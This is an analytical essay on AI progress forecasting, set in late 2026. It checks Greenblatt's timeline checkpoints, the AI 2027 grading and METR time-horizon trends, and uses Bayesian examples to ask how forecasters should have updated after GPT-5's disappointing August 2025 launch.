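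| Date | Engineering tasks AI usually completes | Speed of research engineers |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | about 1.5 hours | 1.3 times |
| March 2026 | a day | 1.8 times |
| June 2026 | two weeks | almost 3 times |
| September 2026 | many months | about 5 times |
| December 2026 | nearly all research engineering | no longer limited by people |

Greenblatt himself expected December 2026 to look roughly like the March row, with engineers working about 1.75 times as fast.

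### The checkpoints in December 2026

AI systems complete much shorter tasks than the timeline predicted. If "many months" means four, the timeline required almost nine doublings in task length between October 2025 and September 2026, or a doubling every five or six weeks. METR's latest estimate was a doubling about every 110 days. Greenblatt's rule of thumb is to halve METR's time horizon to estimate the length of real engineering tasks AI can complete inside an AI company. This reduces GPT-6 Astra's time horizon from a work week to two and a half days, which is past the March checkpoint but well short of the June one.

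OpenAI's own record is weaker. In October, its agents completed 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks unaided, which is below even the March checkpoint, though Greenblatt meant a random sample of tasks and OpenAI's researchers choose theirs.

AI did much better on large projects that a program can check. Under the timeline, AI would usually complete these, such as rewriting an entire compiler in another language, by October or November 2026. In April, Greenblatt reported in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) that models could already do some of this work. He gave AI agents two huge software projects, and they completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on each, though the code quality was low and he had to remind them to keep going.

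Greenblatt had expected the 50% time horizon on such tasks to be about 4 times as long as on METR's, but it now looked about 20 times as long. On these tasks, an AI system can write tests for its work and fix its mistakes until they pass, so one error seldom ruins the project. He raised his estimate of the chance that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. He also found that models still had poor judgment about which ideas to pursue, and such judgment matters more in research than in rewriting a compiler.

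The speed of research is the hardest checkpoint to judge. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reports that Anthropic's staff informally put their speed-up at about 12 times, far beyond the September checkpoint. She also estimated the speed-up that METR's doubling would require. Because some progress comes from more computing power, algorithms would have to improve 2 to 3 times as fast as before. Researchers also need computing power for their experiments. If labor and computing power matter equally, labor would have to speed up by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises the figure to perhaps 10.

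Cotra's estimate is close to what the staff reported, but it isn't independent confirmation, because it starts from METR's finding, which rests on Anthropic's data. In its review of an earlier Anthropic staff survey, METR objected that people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to such questions.

Greenblatt had considered the argument that AI would speed up its own development, but expected the effect to be small at first. He guessed that making engineers ten times faster might speed up overall progress by only about 70%. If the staff are right, the November figures are broadly consistent with that guess. But he underestimated how soon the speed-up would come, as he had put the chance of a more than tenfold gain by the end of 2026 at about 15%.

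The last checkpoint required AI to be able to do nearly all research engineering by early December 2026. No public evidence suggests that it could, though unreleased models may be further along. Greenblatt had said in advance that if progress fell between his forecast and the timeline, he would expect powerful AI sooner and Anthropic should expect it later. The task lengths were between the two.

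### Grading the AI 2027 scenario

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project compared its quantitative predictions for 2025, made in the scenario behind those checkpoints, with what happened. It concluded that progress had run at about 65% of the forecast pace.

| Measure | Forecast for 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the coding test SWE-bench Verified | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
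| OpenAI's yearly revenue rate | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Date when OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

The group got 65% by averaging over categories of prediction, because seven of the fifteen predictions concerned computing power. A simple average of all fifteen gives 75%. METR's 80% time horizon was almost exactly on the pace of a typical path from the group's April 2025 model, but at only 66% of the pace of the group's published graph, which contained an error.

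If progress continued at 65% of the forecast speed, the rapid automation that the scenario set in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The group moved these dates to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 to allow for slower growth in computing power and staff. Scaling a forecast's speed can correct for bias, but it assumes that the error will stay proportional.

The error soon stopped being proportional. By April the group had moved its forecasts earlier, and on November 10, five days after METR's report on Anthropic, it moved them earlier again. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI, which put this measure five months ahead of the scenario. Greenblatt's squeezed timeline reaches the same point in about December 2026, so on this measure alone Anthropic's forecast was roughly on schedule.

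All of the update's forecasters now think that AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. In August, even the most bullish of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The forecasters also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

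Lifland and colleagues used several methods to forecast when AI will be able to replace the researchers, and got dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of the methods start from Anthropic's figures or from METR's reading of them. If those are misleading, most of the dates will be wrong in the same direction.

The group's model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up this large by November, so either the model or the measurement is wrong. The low end of METR's range is 1.3 times the historical rate. If AI caused 80% of that gain, its contribution would be about 1.24 times, which is within the 1.15 to 1.3 times that Greenblatt had expected this year, according to Mowshowitz. A speed-up at the low end would therefore not be very surprising. In February, the same measure had been among those lagging behind the scenario, partly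 because the group had revised its estimate of the starting point.

The AI Futures Project also has a stake, since it campaigns for a pause or slowdown in AI development and alarming forecasts help its case. But it moved its forecasts later during 2025, whereas an unreliable alarmist would move them earlier every time. Others without a stake in Anthropic's success reacted the same way. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, wrote that AI was speeding up research much more than he had realized.

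The trend forecast has also changed. Epoch AI found that reasoning models were improving roughly two to three times as fast as other models, so a forecaster who fits a line only to recent models will expect powerful AI much sooner than one who includes earlier models. Each of these changes has brought outside forecasts closer to Anthropic's, but few of the forecasters expect its early 2027 date to be right. Greenblatt's deadline of July 2027 is seven months away, and a company could reach the milestone before then without releasing the system that proves it.

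## When the promise is missed and the trend continues

In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, a model that Altman had been promoting for months. Many users and journalists found it disappointing, but METR's measurement of the model was close to the existing trend. Forecasters who agreed on both facts still disagreed about how to revise their forecasts, which can now be checked against sixteen more months of data.

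### What OpenAI promised and what METR measured

The name GPT-5 was part of the promise, because GPT-4 had been a dramatic improvement on GPT-3 and people expected a similar jump. In December 2024 OpenAI had also announced test results for its reasoning model o3 that were well above what forecasters expected.

Altman raised expectations further. In July he said on a podcast that GPT-5 had answered a question he couldn't, and that he had felt useless beside it. The night before the launch he posted a picture of the Death Star, the planet-destroying space station in *Star Wars*. At a briefing, he compared GPT-3 to a high school student, GPT-4 to a college student and GPT-5 to a "PhD-level expert" in any topic (BBC, *OpenAI claims GPT-5 model boosts ChatGPT to 'PhD level'*). He also called GPT-5 a "significant step along our path to AGI" (PBS, *OpenAI releases hotly anticipated GPT-5 update*).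 AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is OpenAI's term for systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI promised "a significant leap in intelligence over all our previous models" in its announcement, *Introducing GPT-5* (2025).

Nobody could check any of this against a number. The announcement did include test scores, such as 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified, which tests how well a model fixes problems in real software. But OpenAI had run only 477 of the 500 tasks, the ones it had validated on its own systems. Counting the other 23 as failures would lower the score to about 71%.

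The launch went badly. OpenAI withdrew its older models without warning, and the router that was supposed to send hard questions to a slower reasoning model malfunctioned. Users who missed GPT-4o, an older and more flattering model, complained until the company brought it back. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* collected press reactions. *New Scientist* took the modest gains as a sign that AI progress was slowing, the *New Yorker* asked, "What if A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?", and the *Financial Times* asked whether AI was "hitting a wall".

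When GPT-5 came out, METR estimated the model's 50% time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, compared with 1 hour 32 minutes for o3, which OpenAI had released in April. The 80% horizon rose from 20 minutes to 25.

Whether GPT-5 was on trend depends on which trend is used. METR's long-run doubling time was then about 210 days. Starting from o3, that pace gives a time horizon of 2 hours 14 minutes on GPT-5's release date, almost exactly what METR measured. But horizons had been doubling about every 135 days during 2025, and that pace gives 2 hours 44 minutes. Greenblatt (2025) was using the faster pace when he called GPT-5 "slightly below trend" on Bluesky. METR's interval for GPT-5 ran from about 1 to 4.5 hours, too wide to distinguish between the two paces.

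### Whether progress had stalled

The argument that progress had stalled rested mainly on comparing GPT-5's release with GPT-4's. When asked for his evidence, the *New Scientist* reporter pointed Obsolete to two older tests. On MMLU, a broad knowledge test, GPT-3 scored 44% and GPT-4 scored 86%, while GPT-5 added only a few points. On the coding test HumanEval, the three models scored 0%, 67% and 93.4%. Neither test left GPT-5 much room to improve. On MMLU, it could have gained at most 14 points, compared with GPT-4's gain of 42.

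Time horizons have no such ceiling at this level. METR put GPT-3 at 9 seconds, GPT-4 at about 5 minutes and GPT-5 at 2 hours 17 minutes. Obsolete concedes that this looks like a slight slowdown, because the horizon grew 33-fold between GPT-3 and GPT-4 and only 27-fold between GPT-4 and GPT-5. But the first step took 34 months and the second took 29, so the horizon doubled every 6.7 months on the way to GPT-4 and every 6.1 months on the way to GPT-5, a slight speedup.

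The jump to GPT-5 felt smaller because OpenAI and its rivals had already released most of the improvement in earlier models. By August 2025, users had spent months with o3 and its competitors, and they compared GPT-5 with those models. If OpenAI had called o3 "GPT-5" in December 2024, the name would probably have seemed deserved.

GPT-5's score alone is weak evidence against a stall. The bottom of METR's interval was one hour, less than o3's horizon, so the data were compatible with no improvement. The better evidence is that three models from two companies set new records in under four months: o3 at 1 hour 32 minutes, Grok 4 (from Elon Musk's xAI) at 1 hour 50 minutes, and GPT-5 at 2 hours 17 minutes.

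Disappointed users also weren't necessarily wrong about their own experience, because a model can be on trend on METR's tasks and add little to a particular person's work. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) from that summer suggested that AI's ability to work alone might be growing faster than the long-run trend. It also described a randomized trial in which experienced programmers took 19% longer on their tasks when they could use AI tools, although they thought the tools had sped them up. When METR gave an AI agent some of those tasks, the agent's code often passed the automatic tests but very rarely passed a human review.

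### A forecast that stayed put and a public that didn't

In *GPT-5*, the forecaster Peter Wildeford thought the launch should change almost nothing. His model had predicted a time horizon of 2.9 hours, with a 90% chance of a result between 1.4 and 4.4 hours. The measurement fell well inside that range, so he kept his median date for AGI at 2033. The test was easy to pass, because the range was wide enough to include o3's score.

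Wildeford did change his mind about how quickly reinforcement learning could scale. After the o3 results, some people had thought companies could scale it up so fast that 2025 would bring extremely rapid progress. He reasoned that GPT-5 should then have been a leap, so the lack of one counted strongly against the idea. Dropping that possibility would normally push a forecast later. His median could stay where it was only if he had given the idea little weight, or if the result had also made him less worried about a stall.

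Mowshowitz argued in *GPT-5* that the public had overreacted to the launch. He compared it with January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model and technology stocks lost about a trillion dollars in value. In his view, people had overrated R1 because of its good presentation and misleading stories about its cost, and underrated GPT-5 for the opposite reasons. Many had judged GPT-5 by its fast version, which answers without much reasoning. He noted that use of OpenAI's models went up after the launch.

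Mowshowitz worried most about the reaction in Washington. Two days after the launch, David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, wrote that the "Doomer narratives were wrong". Obsolete connects the disappointment with President Trump's decision soon afterwards to let Nvidia sell its H20 chips to China. This is doubtful because Nvidia had said in July, before the launch, that the government would allow the sales. Mowshowitz thought that GPT-5 had only given officials a new argument for policies they already wanted. People did overreact, but it is hard to find a decision that the overreaction changed.

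### Greenblatt's update

Greenblatt made the most careful argument that the launch should change forecasts. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he lowered his probability that AI would be able to fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%, but lowered his probability for the start of 2033 only from 50% to 45%.

He estimated that horizons had grown about 50% faster in 2025 than over the long run, and he counted this as evidence that AI was not about to level off. But at the start of the year he had taken seriously the possibility of much faster growth, because companies were greatly increasing their spending on reinforcement learning. He thought this might produce a 50% horizon of eight hours by August, which would have required the horizon to double about every seven weeks from o3 onward.

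Greenblatt thought research might start to speed up substantially once AI could complete month-long tasks 80% of the time. GPT-5 could complete 25-minute tasks at that rate, so reaching month-long tasks would take between eight and nine doublings. At the pace he expected, a doubling about every 170 days, that would take four years. Getting there by the start of 2028 would require a doubling every 96 days, and he gave that a 25% chance. Even then, he expected fully automating research engineering to take substantially more than another year, and automating the rest of AI research to take longer still.

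Greenblatt had his own reasons to expect that very fast progress was possible, and the first seven months of 2025 counted against them. He would have had the same reason to lower his forecast if Altman had made no promises.

### Whether GPT-5 was a fair test

One reply to the disappointment is that GPT-5 was a cheaper product, not an attempt at a much bigger model. OpenAI had used roughly a hundred times as much computing power to train GPT-4 as GPT-3, and about ten times as much for GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, as for GPT-4. GPT-5 doesn't seem to have been a large increase over GPT-4.5. Wildeford guessed from its speed that OpenAI had built it on a smaller model, and he doubted that the company would have the computing power for a model ten times the size of GPT-4.5 before the end of the year.

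Altman gave a similar explanation. He said that OpenAI could have made "another giant model", but that it was short of chips and would have had to disappoint many people who wanted to use it, so it aimed for a model that was cheap to run. Altman had an interest in giving this explanation, but it fits OpenAI's business. About 98% of ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users paid nothing, so the cost of each answer mattered a great deal. If he is right, we can't tell from GPT-5 what a much larger model would do.

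Skeptics answered that the model's size was itself evidence, because OpenAI had had more than two years and billions of dollars, and would surely have given the name GPT-5 to a far bigger and better model if it could have built one. Wildeford reported a rumor that OpenAI had considered GPT-4.5, o1 and o3 for the name and decided none was good enough. GPT-4.5 had also underwhelmed people despite its size. Greenblatt thought OpenAI's choice was some evidence that the company saw weak returns from more pretraining.

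The small model was modest evidence for the skeptics' view. Suppose a company with so many free users would release a small model half the time if larger models still brought big gains, and 90% of the time if they didn't. The likelihood ratio is then 1.8 in favor of weak returns from larger models. But scale was only one source of progress. Reinforcement learning was another, and both had helped keep METR's curve rising.

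Later evidence supports the skeptics about 2025 but not about the period that followed. The pretraining figures OpenAI published in November 2026 improved slowly until the end of 2025 and then about seven times faster.

### Updating on a leap, a trend and a stall

Bayes' rule can combine these arguments. Suppose that before the launch, an analyst thinks AI progress might be about to leap far above the trend, stay on it, or stall. She believes some of the excitement, so she gives a leap 25%, the trend 60% and a stall 15%. METR then reports a result that is on trend.

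She next estimates how probable that result was in each case. If progress is on trend, she might put it at 60%, because METR's estimates are noisy and can easily place a single model too high or too low. She might put it at only 10% if a leap were under way, and at, say, 15% in a stall, where one model could still look on trend by luck. A second analyst, who never believed the promise and had given a leap only a 5% chance, agrees with these probabilities.

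| | Leap | On trend | Stall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of an on-trend result | 10% | 60% | 15% |
| Hopeful analyst, before | 25% | 60% | 15% |
| Hopeful analyst, after | 6% | 88% | 6% |
| Doubtful analyst, before | 5% | 75% | 20% |
| Doubtful analyst, after | 1% | 93% | 6% |

For the hopeful analyst, multiplying each starting probability by the probability of the result gives 0.025, 0.36 and 0.0225. Dividing each of these by their total, 0.4075, gives the final probabilities. The chance of a leap has fallen by three-quarters and the chance of a stall by more than half.

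How much a missed promise changes a forecast depends on how much the chance of a leap contributed to it. Suppose AI has a 60% chance of automating AI research by 2029 if there is a leap, 10% if progress stays on trend and 1% if it stalls. For 2033, suppose the chances are 90%, 50% and 10%.

| | By 2029, before | By 2029, after | By 2033, before | By 2033, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopeful analyst | 21% | 13% | 54% | 50% |
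| Doubtful analyst | 11% | 10% | 44% | 48% |

The hopeful analyst's forecasts change much as Greenblatt's did, with a large cut for 2029 and a small one for 2033. The doubtful analyst's 2029 forecast barely moves, and her 2033 forecast goes up slightly because a stall now looks less likely. After seeing the same evidence, the two analysts end up with similar forecasts.

The inputs are invented, and the least certain is the probability that a stalled field would have produced an on-trend result. METR's interval was so wide that this probability might have been 40%. In that case, the probability the hopeful analyst gives to a stall falls only from 15% to 13%, while the probability she gives to a leap still falls to 6%. GPT-5 was therefore much stronger evidence against a leap than against a stall.

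The missed promise lowers a forecast only as far as the promise, or some other reason to expect a leap, had raised it. Altman's promise shouldn't have raised it much. It would justify moving from 5% to 25% only if he were more than six times as likely to make it when a leap was coming as when one wasn't. With a ratio of 1.5, the figure for the chip executive who might announce a prototype that didn't exist, an analyst should move from 5% to about 7%. Someone who had gone to 25% because of the promise had trusted it too much, and the fall to 6% mostly corrects that mistake.

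### What to change after a miss

An analyst should trust Altman's descriptions of OpenAI's products somewhat less. How much less depends on how often a careful executive would call an ordinary release a significant leap. If careful executives would do it half the time and habitual promoters 90% of the time, an analyst who was 30% confident that Altman was careful should now be 19% confident. The drop is modest because people expect some exaggeration at a launch. It applies more to Altman's general claims about progress than to OpenAI's specific ones, which outsiders can test. One example is the announcement's claim that GPT-5's reasoning answers contained about 80% fewer factual errors than o3's.

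She should also consider a leap less likely, at least one arriving soon by the route people had expected. Greenblatt still allowed for a breakthrough, but he no longer expected steady improvement of known methods to bring full automation before 2028.

Her confidence in the trend should rise a little, because one more on-trend model lengthens the record and makes the trend slightly less likely to bend soon. Greenblatt considered this a reasonable argument for raising his 2033 forecast, but thought the evidence against unusually fast progress outweighed it.

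More confidence in a trend can move the median forecast date later. A commenter on Wildeford's post pointed out that an on-trend result should mainly narrow the range of possible dates. Forecasts of when something will happen usually have a long tail of very late dates, so the average is later than the median. If the range narrows but the average stays the same, the median moves later, toward the average. The commenter thought the effect might be very small, and for a single model it surely is.

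The missed promise is no reason to lower the trend forecast. An analyst who lowers METR's figure because the launch was disappointing is wrongly treating the disappointment as a second measurement.

### When a missed promise is evidence about the trend

Some missed promises do provide evidence about the technology. This is most likely when the speaker has good inside information, usually reports it accurately, and misses the promise before anyone outside has measured anything.

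Suppose a chip company has met nine of its last ten launch dates, and its next chip is late. If the chip program is on track, the chance of a miss is 10%. If a technical limit is slowing the company down, the chance might be 60%. The likelihood ratio is 6, so the delay alone would raise an analyst's probability of a slowdown from 10% to 40%. If the company misses nearly every date whether or not there is a slowdown, the same delay would leave her probability at about 10%.

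The GPT-5 launch met only part of this condition. Altman had private information, since he had used the model and knew what else OpenAI had tried. But he wasn't known for cautious forecasts, and METR's figure came out with the model, so there was no period when the missed promise had to substitute for a measurement.

An executive's inside data may also be ambiguous. METR wrote that much of the evidence Anthropic had redacted from the October 2026 assessment had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain about it. An executive who makes a confident promise from such data may be interpreting it too optimistically. In that case, missing the promise shows only that the executive misread the data.

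A miss also matters when the measurement falls at the same time. Suppose METR had measured GPT-5's time horizon at one hour. An analyst might give that result a 2% chance if a leap was coming, 10% if progress was on trend and 60% in a stall. The hopeful analyst's probabilities would then become 3% for a leap, 39% for the trend and 58% for a stall. Most of that change comes from the low score, but the promise helps her interpret it. A poor score from a small, unpromoted model could mean that the company was saving money, whereas a poor score from its most heavily promoted model suggests that it tried and failed. Intel's abandoned 4 GHz chip was a miss of this kind, because clock speeds stopped rising at the same time.

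However, the fall has to be across the whole field, not just at one company. In February 2026, METR added two models to its chart on the same day. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex had a lower horizon than OpenAI's previous model, while Claude Opus 4.6 raised the record with a horizon more than double its predecessor's. Someone who followed only OpenAI might have suspected a slowdown.

A broken promise can break a trend if the spending behind the trend depends on people believing the promise. Chip makers kept transistor counts on Moore's schedule partly by investing as if the schedule would hold. AI companies buy much of their computing power with investors' money, and disappointed investors might stop funding them. An analyst can check for this by watching funding rounds, data center orders and revenue.

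Investment and revenue were still growing when GPT-5 disappointed people in August 2025. Investors had valued OpenAI at $157 billion at the end of 2024 and were discussing a valuation of $500 billion when GPT-5 came out. Wildeford forecast that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would have a combined annual revenue rate of $32 billion at the end of 2025, nearly twice what the companies had projected when the year began. A reader of *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) even expected the disappointment to increase spending, because rivals such as Meta would see that they could still take the lead. Investment continued, though it is hard to know whether the disappointment attracted any of it.

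### The August 2025 forecasts in late 2026

By November 2026, METR's measurements put the longest horizon at about a work week, or 40 hours. The table shows the horizon that different doubling times would have implied for November 20, starting from GPT-5. The last column starts from about three and a half hours because METR raised its GPT-5 estimate by 55% when it added longer tasks in January 2026. That column is the better comparison, although METR changed the tasks again before November.

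| Doubling time | Where it comes from | Starting from 2 h 17 min | Starting from 3½ h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 210 days | long-run trend as of August 2025 | 11 hours | 17 hours |
| 170 days | Greenblatt's expectation | 16 hours | 24 hours |
| 135 days | pace during 2025 | 26 hours | 40 hours |
| 96 days | path Greenblatt gave a 25% chance | 68 hours | 105 hours |

The claim that progress had stalled did worst, because a real stall would have left the horizon at a few hours. The best remaining defense of the claim is that METR's tasks are unlike real work, as Naam's comparison with figures from inside OpenAI and Google suggests. But OpenAI's internal success rates also rose in 2026.

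Wildeford and Mowshowitz were right that the launch was no reason to expect slower progress. The curve kept its 2025 pace, and Mowshowitz's warning against treating GPT-5 as proof that AGI was far off seems more justified now than it did at the time.

Greenblatt was right that the leap he had been watching for hadn't come. METR's estimates passed eight hours only with Opus 4.6, six months after the date he had considered possible. But he underestimated the trend. He thought o3 might have been a one-time jump, after which progress would fall back toward its old rate, and he expected 170-day doublings. The actual horizon in November was about 1.7 times what that rate implied.

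Others later made the same bet. Cotra reached her January 2026 forecast of 24 hours by starting from the long-run trend, which implied somewhat less than 20, and adding a little in case the recent pace was real. Her 80th percentile was about 40 hours, which METR's measurements reached six weeks before the date she was forecasting for. *METR time horizons now 10x year* (2026) reported that horizons had been growing tenfold a year since 2024, a doubling every 110 days, but predicted a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. METR's latest estimate of the doubling time is still about 110 days.

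The slope remains somewhat uncertain. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had used stronger professionals to time the harder tasks. If METR had, the times for those tasks would be too short, and the true growth would be faster than the chart shows.

In April 2026 Greenblatt reversed his update and gave a probability of just under 30% for automated AI research by the end of 2028, using a slightly looser definition than before. Redwood Research puts his estimate for full automation at perhaps 26%, about the same as at the start of 2025. Two generations of models in a row had beaten his expectations, and he no longer expected progress to be slower in 2026 than in 2025.

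The curve explains only part of that reversal. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's update from that spring calculated that, on the latest trend, AI would reach 80% success on month-long tasks in February 2029, only about six months sooner than Greenblatt's August post had implied. But Greenblatt's median date for full automation was now about two years earlier than before. Much of the rest of the change came from evidence outside METR's chart, including very large software projects he had watched AI agents complete.
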